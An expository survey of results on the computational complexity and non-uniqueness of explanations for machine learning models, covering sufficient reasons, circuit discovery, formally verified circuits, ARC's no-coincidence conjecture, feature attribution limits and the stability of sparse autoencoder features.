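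A decision tree has no such ranking. The questions on an applicant's path always form a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist. Suppose a tree always tests box 1 and then box 2, and approves exactly when box 2 is ticked. Each path has two questions, but the answer for box 2 is enough. In a large tree, the shortest reason may depend on many branches that the applicant never reached. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard even for ordinary trees, whose branches never rejoin.

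The order reverses for counting, but the gap is less serious. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the exact count for linear classifiers if the weights are small whole numbers, and approximate it otherwise. Under standard assumptions, it can do neither efficiently for multilayer networks.

Networks with only a few layers are already hard to explain, so these complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, which treats the number of changed inputs as a small parameter. Under a further assumption about that scale, and for networks whose weights don't have too many digits, finding the smallest change is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36.

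### Rule sets, ensembles and unneeded inputs

Some explanations are hard to compute even when the model is easy to read. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied decision trees, sets of if-then rules and ordered lists of rules, and found that most of the explanation problems they considered are NP-hard in general. Many of their proofs start from the problem of deciding whether a model gives the same answer in every case. The smallest sufficient reason is empty exactly when it does, because then no feature matters. A method that always finds the smallest reason would therefore also solve this problem, which is hard for a long set of overlapping rules. Some explanation problems become manageable when a particular quantity is small, such as the number of rules or the length of the explanation.

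Combining models can make their decisions much harder to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) considers ensembles, in which several models vote on each decision. With just two linear models, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is NP-complete. With five, finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, although it is easy for a single linear model.

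The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly T. One linear model can output yes when the chosen numbers total at least T, and another can output yes when they total at most T. Both output yes only when the total is exactly T, so determining whether the ensemble ever outputs yes solves the subset-sum problem.

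Explanations are easier to find for a model made of only a few decision trees. Each input reaches one leaf in each tree, so an algorithm only has to check the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 100 trees with ten leaves each have 10^100. An engineer who wants explanations would therefore do better to use a few deep trees than many shallow ones. The exception is finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for a single tree.

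Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a case in which explaining a model's overall behavior is easier than explaining one decision. They allow a sufficient reason to be right with a chosen probability instead of always. Suppose a bank approves every two-box form except the one with box 1 empty and box 2 ticked, all forms are equally common, and an applicant ticks both boxes. If neither box is fixed, a random form gets the same decision as this applicant 75% of the time. If only box 2 is fixed as ticked, that falls to 50%. Because adding a box can make the explanation worse, a search that tries to explain one decision by dropping boxes one at a time can stop too early.

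This can't happen when we average over all applicants. With nothing fixed, two random forms get the same decision 62.5% of the time, and with box 2 fixed, the average rises to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more inputs never lowers this average. Dropping inputs one at a time therefore leads to a subset-minimal explanation, and for a given data set this takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly. For a single decision by a neural network, the corresponding problem is NP-hard. However, the average covers only the examples in the data set, so the explanation may fail on others.

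Proving that a model uses more information than it needs is hard for a similar reason. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when we can remove an input without changing any decision. We can prove that an input is necessary by finding two cases that differ only in that input but get different decisions, but to prove that it is unnecessary, we have to rule out every such pair. Simas shows that deciding whether an input is unnecessary is coNP-complete for compactly described systems with yes/no inputs, even when they choose between only two actions.

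The answer also depends on which inputs we allow. Simas examined a decision tree that recognizes digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce the tree's predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to reproduce them on all 4.3 billion possible combinations. Simas could check all the combinations by comparing the tree's leaves instead of running the tree on each one. The result is about how many blocks the tree needs, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model could compute the same function.

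### Finding circuits inside networks

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended this kind of analysis from a model's inputs to the neurons inside multilayer networks. They define a sufficient circuit as a connected set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are switched off. They distinguish circuits that must do this for one given input from circuits that must do it for every possible input.

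| Problem | One given input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output (ablation) | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons whose activity, copied from a run on another input, also carries over that run's output (patching) | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
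| Check that removing any few neurons from a chosen group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Easy | Open |

It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample. We can run the network on all the examples and compare each neuron's activity with a threshold.

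Finding an approximate answer is still difficult. For the first four problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, and efficient methods that can come as close to it as the user likes. They also rule out three kinds of method that may occasionally fail or run slowly. These results depend on P differing from NP or on related assumptions.

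Looking only for small circuits doesn't help enough either. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible circuits of ten neurons. For some NP-hard problems, the number of steps grows like 2^k × n, where k is the small quantity and n is the total size, so k = 10 and n = 1,000 would take only about a million steps. Under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, no method of this type exists for finding sufficient circuits, even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight are also small. The robustness check in the fifth row is an exception when the chosen group is small, because a computer can test every subset of the group. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets.

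The easy circuit problem requires much less than a minimal circuit. We put the neurons in any order, knowing that the network works with none removed and fails with all removed. Suppose there are 1,000, and the output is unchanged when we remove the first 500. We then try the first 750, and if that changes the output, we try the first 625. After about ten tests, we know a number j such that the output is unchanged when we remove the first j neurons but changes when we remove one more. The remaining neurons form a sufficient circuit, and the first of them is essential to it, though hundreds of the others may be doing nothing.

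Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of circuit discovery. A popular automated method tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the output changes little. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part. The circuits it finds may contain many unnecessary neurons and may match the model on the tested inputs but not on others.

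### Are trained networks easier?

These are all worst-case results. They show that no method is fast on every network, but most networks, or the ones people actually train, could still be easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues list their reliance on worst-case analysis as a limitation.

The hard networks in such proofs are deliberately constructed. For inputs of 0 or 1, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) reverses its input, and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. By combining such units, we can turn any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Checking whether the network ever outputs 1 is then the same as checking whether the formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a network like this.

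Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they believe the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. These failures are weak evidence of computational hardness, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that the NP-complete problems in their table can be translated into questions about logical formulas, which existing programs handle reasonably well in practice.

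A problem that counts as easy in theory can still take too long to solve at the scale of modern AI. Suppose a method removes one part of a network per pass and tests every remaining part each time. For a network with a billion parts, that could take about 5 × 10^17 tests.

### Circuits with guarantees

In small networks, researchers can find circuits and prove that they are faithful. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) combine circuit discovery with a verifier, a program that can prove facts about a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. They give the network and a copy of the candidate circuit the same input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. They start with the whole network and go through its parts one at a time, removing a part only if the verifier proves that the outputs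 will stay within that tolerance.

They compared this with the usual approach, which tests only sample images. Each circuit had to match the model on a batch of three images, and the proofs also covered every small change to the images' pixels. The circuits' parts were neurons in the digit network and filters (small pattern detectors applied across an image) in the other three. The table gives averages.

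| Network's task | Parts in network | Parts kept, sampling | Parts kept, with proof | Time, sampling | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Recognizing digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |

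The proven circuits were only slightly larger but far more reliable. Depending on the network, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits from sampling stayed within the tolerance for all the small changes. These figures exclude the 1% to 5% of cases where the verifier ran out of time.

Hadad and colleagues also proved a different guarantee, in which the removed parts can take any values they would take over a range of inputs. This took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero or to their average met this standard only 33% to 63% of the time.

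A search that removes one part at a time can still end with a larger circuit than necessary. Suppose a network adds three parts that compute max(0, x), −max(0, x) and x. The first two cancel, so the output is x. Removing any single part changes the output for positive x, so the search stops with all three, although the third alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They give conditions that ensure this, one of which is that the values permitted for the removed parts include all the values those parts can take in the tested region.

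Under the same conditions, a computer can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. If removing part A breaks the match, and so does removing parts B and C together, every faithful circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. For the digit network, the one-at-a-time search sometimes found a circuit whose size equaled a lower bound of this kind.

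These results are consistent with the hardness theorems because the networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters. In the photograph network, the search took about 41 seconds per part. At that rate, a million parts would take 1.3 years, and verification gets much harder as networks grow. The guarantees also cover only slight variations of three images, so they don't establish how the network recognizes a digit or a traffic sign in general.

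### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center is looking for reasons that a computer can check, whether or not a person could follow them. It formulated its conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about the reversible circuits described earlier, which scramble strings of 3n bits but never turn an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. The Center expects every such circuit to have a structural reason for this.

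A circuit that flips every bit is a simple example. If the input ends in zeros, the output ends in ones, and anyone can check this by looking at the last n bits.

Formally, the conjecture is that there is a single polynomial-time checking program that accepts some explanation for every circuit with the surprising property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Each explanation's length can be at most polynomial in the circuit's size.

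The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n, so that only those 2n bits matter. They have 2^n settings that end in n zeros, and each has a probability of about 1/2^n of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. On average, one setting gives such an output, but in about 37% of these circuits none does, so those circuits have the property. The checker has to accept them, and it might do so on the grounds that their first n bits never change. It may then also accept the other 63%, which lack the property. The conjecture allows this because circuits of this kind are a tiny share of all random ones. If the checker had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false.

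The Center first considered circuits that output 1 for every input, but a checker could test those on a few random inputs without needing an explanation. Sampling doesn't work for the zeros property, because with n = 100 a typical random circuit breaks the pattern on only about one in 10^30 of the relevant inputs.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checker fails, either by missing some circuit with the property or by accepting too many random ones. A single circuit would not be enough, because it could be added to the checker as a special case. The Center's Eric Neyman notes that a refutation need not produce a specific circuit. A refutation would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP, because a perfect checker would exist if NP equaled coNP.

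The one exception is if random circuits have the property far more often than expected, in which case a circuit having it wouldn't be a coincidence. Jacob Hilton, also of the Center, thinks this is very unlikely but says they would have to abandon the conjecture if that happened.

The evidence for the conjecture is limited. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for the property was obvious from looking at the circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Disproving one of those stronger versions would cast doubt on the weak version or on the extra assumption. Neyman suggests in the original post that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

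Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to understand neural networks. An explanation of polynomial length could be longer than the network. Finding one could also be intractable, because the conjecture guarantees only that an explanation exists and is quick to check. The Center wants to use such explanations to estimate the risk of rare, dangerous behavior. It says that a refutation of the conjecture might lead it to give up its belief that networks are explainable in the sense it means.

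The Alignment Research Center's 2026 update, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a usable explanation. It also discusses a worst case in which someone has disguised the network. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that a fast observer can learn nothing from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were disguised this way, inspecting the finished weights would be hopeless. The Center proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it appears. This would avoid searching for the structure afterward, but it requires access to the whole training process and a way to recognize structure when it forms.

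## Can one explanation be shown to be the right one?

A model may have more than one faithful explanation. If two explanations pass the same tests, a researcher needs some other reason to choose between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity.

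### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a rule that outputs yes when exactly one of its two inputs is yes. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could list every possible circuit.

One of the two ways researchers usually look for explanations is to find a circuit that performs the task on its own and then work out what its neurons compute. Here, an interpretation assigned each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and was valid if the operations matched the neurons' activity at every step.

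Researchers can also start with an algorithm, such as "at least one box is ticked, and not both", and look for neurons that carry its intermediate results. To test a match, they copy those neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another. The match is perfect if the output is always what the algorithm predicts.

When Méloux and colleagues started with the location, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the rule perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started with an algorithm, they tried only two candidates and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

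Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logical rules at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four rules, so the problem may be less severe in networks trained on more tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

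### Living with several explanations

Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example if one is more detailed. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they concern the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. By this definition, most of the explanations they found for the XOR network are incompatible.

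Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. One is to accept any explanation that helps people predict or control the model. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Another is to tighten the standard so that an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. A third is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues don't show that either stricter standard would leave only one explanation, and they think it possible that no standard would.

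The practical response is reasonable for many purposes, but it can fail when someone wants to remove a behavior. If two separate circuits can each produce it, disabling one may leave the behavior intact.

### Evidence from language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched three small language models for separate groups of neurons with the same effect. The models answered two-step questions, including a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had on a question about the intermediate step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate step as its answer, such as "Simba" for the riddle.

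Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

However, different circuits can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search method picks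 from a family of interchangeable circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much less agreement. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that identify who receives something in a sentence, varying settings that researchers choose for themselves, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result. Of the combinations tested, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behavior was almost uncorrelated.

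Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement about where the behavior occurs and how widely it is spread. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Some of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone still disagreed 27% of the time. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and varied the analysis, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the inputs, which may explain why their results differ.

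### When different models share an explanation

The reverse problem also occurs, when one explanation fits models that behave differently. Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its contribution to a model's output. Two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case in question with a baseline, which can be a set of typical cases or a single reference case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on all methods with two properties that these share:

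- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income, and the baseline income is $20,000. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the score at $20,000. The table shows three possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

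| Model | Score at $20,000 | At $40,000 | At $50,000 | At $60,000 | Attribution at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

An applicant who earns $50,000 gets the same attribution from models A and B, but a raise would help under A and hurt under B. Models A and C give the same output as each other for any income between $40,000 and $60,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the baseline, which may be far from the cases the applicant cares about.

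The theorem extends this to any two behaviors that a user wants to tell apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Let s be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behavior, that the user identifies it correctly from the attribution, and let t be the same for the second behavior. Then

s + t ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem requires inputs that can vary continuously near the case being explained and a baseline that includes values farther away. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine either behavior near that case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and these methods work for linear models.

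This is a worst-case result. Bilodeau and colleagues also state an average-case result for the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. They claim that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. The claim needs an extra condition, such as baseline inputs that average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline input of 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.556, which is true of about 2% of the models.

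Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. On eight standard data sets, they used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

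Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it. To learn whether a raise would help, we can change the applicant's income and look at the new score. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough runs will reveal any sizable effect. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% from ten pixels of a watermark, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

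Another option is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring whole groups can avoid the problem.

### Comparison with a no-free-lunch theorem

Bilodeau's theorem works much like the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem. An attribution doesn't determine how the model behaves on nearby inputs, just as a learner's data don't determine the labels of unseen inputs. So for every way of reading attributions, there is a model that the user will misjudge. Neither theorem shows that such failures are common, and restricting the class of functions can avoid both results.

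Unlike a learner, who can't look up the missing labels, someone with access to a model can run it again. The attribution theorem therefore limits what one kind of summary can reveal without limiting what people can find out about the model.

### Can simplicity break the tie?

When several explanations fit, choosing the simplest seems natural, and the choice can matter in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. published contradictory explanations of the same model, both apparently valid.

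One difficulty is that the simplest explanation depends on which basic operations we allow. In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for the rule, and four of them matched the network perfectly. In terms of the loan form, two of the four are:

- Formula 1: at least one box is ticked, and it is not true that both are.
- Formula 2: it is not true that either both boxes are ticked or neither is.

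Suppose we count the operations in each formula, including intermediate steps. NAND outputs yes unless both inputs are yes, and NOR outputs yes only if both inputs are no. Either can also reverse a single value if we use that value for both inputs.

| Allowed operations | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NAND | 3 | 5 |
| AND, OR, NOR | 4 | 3 |

When NAND is available, Formula 1 needs one OR, one NAND and one AND. Formula 2 needs an AND for "both", an OR and a NAND for "neither", and another OR and NAND to combine the two and negate the result. If we replace NAND with NOR, Formula 2 needs only an AND and two NORs, while Formula 1 needs an extra step to express "not both".

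Simplicity priors also depend on the choice of language, but the choice matters more here because the explanations are so short. Translating between the two sets of operations adds only one or two steps, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Someone could argue that a particular set of operations suits neural networks best, but simplicity alone can't justify that claim about networks.

Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is a good enough reason to reject a rival explanation. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They report that in their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one.

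I think simplicity has a weaker justification here than in prediction. Two hypotheses that fit the same data usually disagree about new cases, so we can check later whether the simpler one predicted better. We can't do that when two explanations both match a network on every input. Only experiments on the network's internal parts could distinguish them, and these two formulas already pass the standard experiment of that kind.

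The formulas may not be different explanations. They match the same two neurons and differ only in which level of activity counts as "yes", so a neuron that means "not both" in Formula 1 means "both" in Formula 2. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether two equally good explanations really differ before trying to choose between them.

### When are two interpretations equivalent?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares two models without anyone having to write down either interpretation.

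The test makes altered copies of each model by changing only parts that don't contribute to the behavior, so each copy should keep the original's interpretation. It then checks whether model 1's internal activity is closer to its own copy's or to model 2's, and does the same for model 2. If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own copy only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own copy, the score is 0.

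Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the test also detected partial similarity.

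They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on the task Mahale studied. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for it. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the test is right, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion.

The answer still depends on the level of detail. An interpretation that treats the whole model as a single step fits every model with the same behavior, while one that includes every detail of the circuit fits only networks with exactly the same weights. Useful interpretations lie between these extremes, and because they simplify the model, some non-uniqueness is unavoidable. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful notion of equivalence has to depend on a chosen level of detail.

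The test also needs a starting circuit to identify which parts of a model are safe to alter. Sun and Toneva used published circuits for GPT-2 and Pythia. If the choice of circuit depends as heavily on the analyst's settings as Mahale found, the test's results may depend on those settings too.

### Do the features survive a paraphrase?

Researchers often explain a large language model with a replacement network, which imitates part of the model using features that people can label. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's internal activity at one layer, while a transcoder reproduces the output of one of its computing blocks. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the strongest features stay the same when a sentence is reworded.

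The overlap score compares the 20 strongest features before and after a change. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay, and 0.13 means that about 5 do. The table gives averages across layers.

| Model | Autoencoder, one word replaced | Autoencoder, sentence rephrased | Transcoder, one word replaced | Transcoder, sentence rephrased |
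|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

These figures are worse than the overlap for an ordinary paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's internal activity on several paraphrases, drew a box around the results, and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. That point may not correspond to any real sentence. In one example, they replaced "someone" with "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample. The resulting box contained a point where all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, so a safety auditor who relied on those features would have missed the subject of the request.

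They also used a verifier to prove how far a replacement network's output can be from the correct values anywhere in the box. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that the error in any single value is typically below 1, but rewording a sentence can change the model's own activity by about as much. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the worst error for a typical sentence is between 0.06 and 0.23 when one word changes, and between 0.19 and 1.9 when the whole sentence does. The lower figures are errors the search found, and the upper ones are proven limits. Both tend to rise in later layers, so the increase isn't just a result of cautious proofs.

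Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder for GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of possible errors, which reduced the proven limit by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, although the autoencoder became slightly less accurate on the original sentences. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

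Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this remaining instability to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. If rewording changes what the model computes, a faithful explanation should change too. Each proof covers only one layer, and they can't yet combine the proofs into a guarantee for a whole model.

A proven limit on error wouldn't make the features unique, either. Ladner and Althoff cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Two such autoencoders could reproduce the model's activity closely and still represent it with different features.
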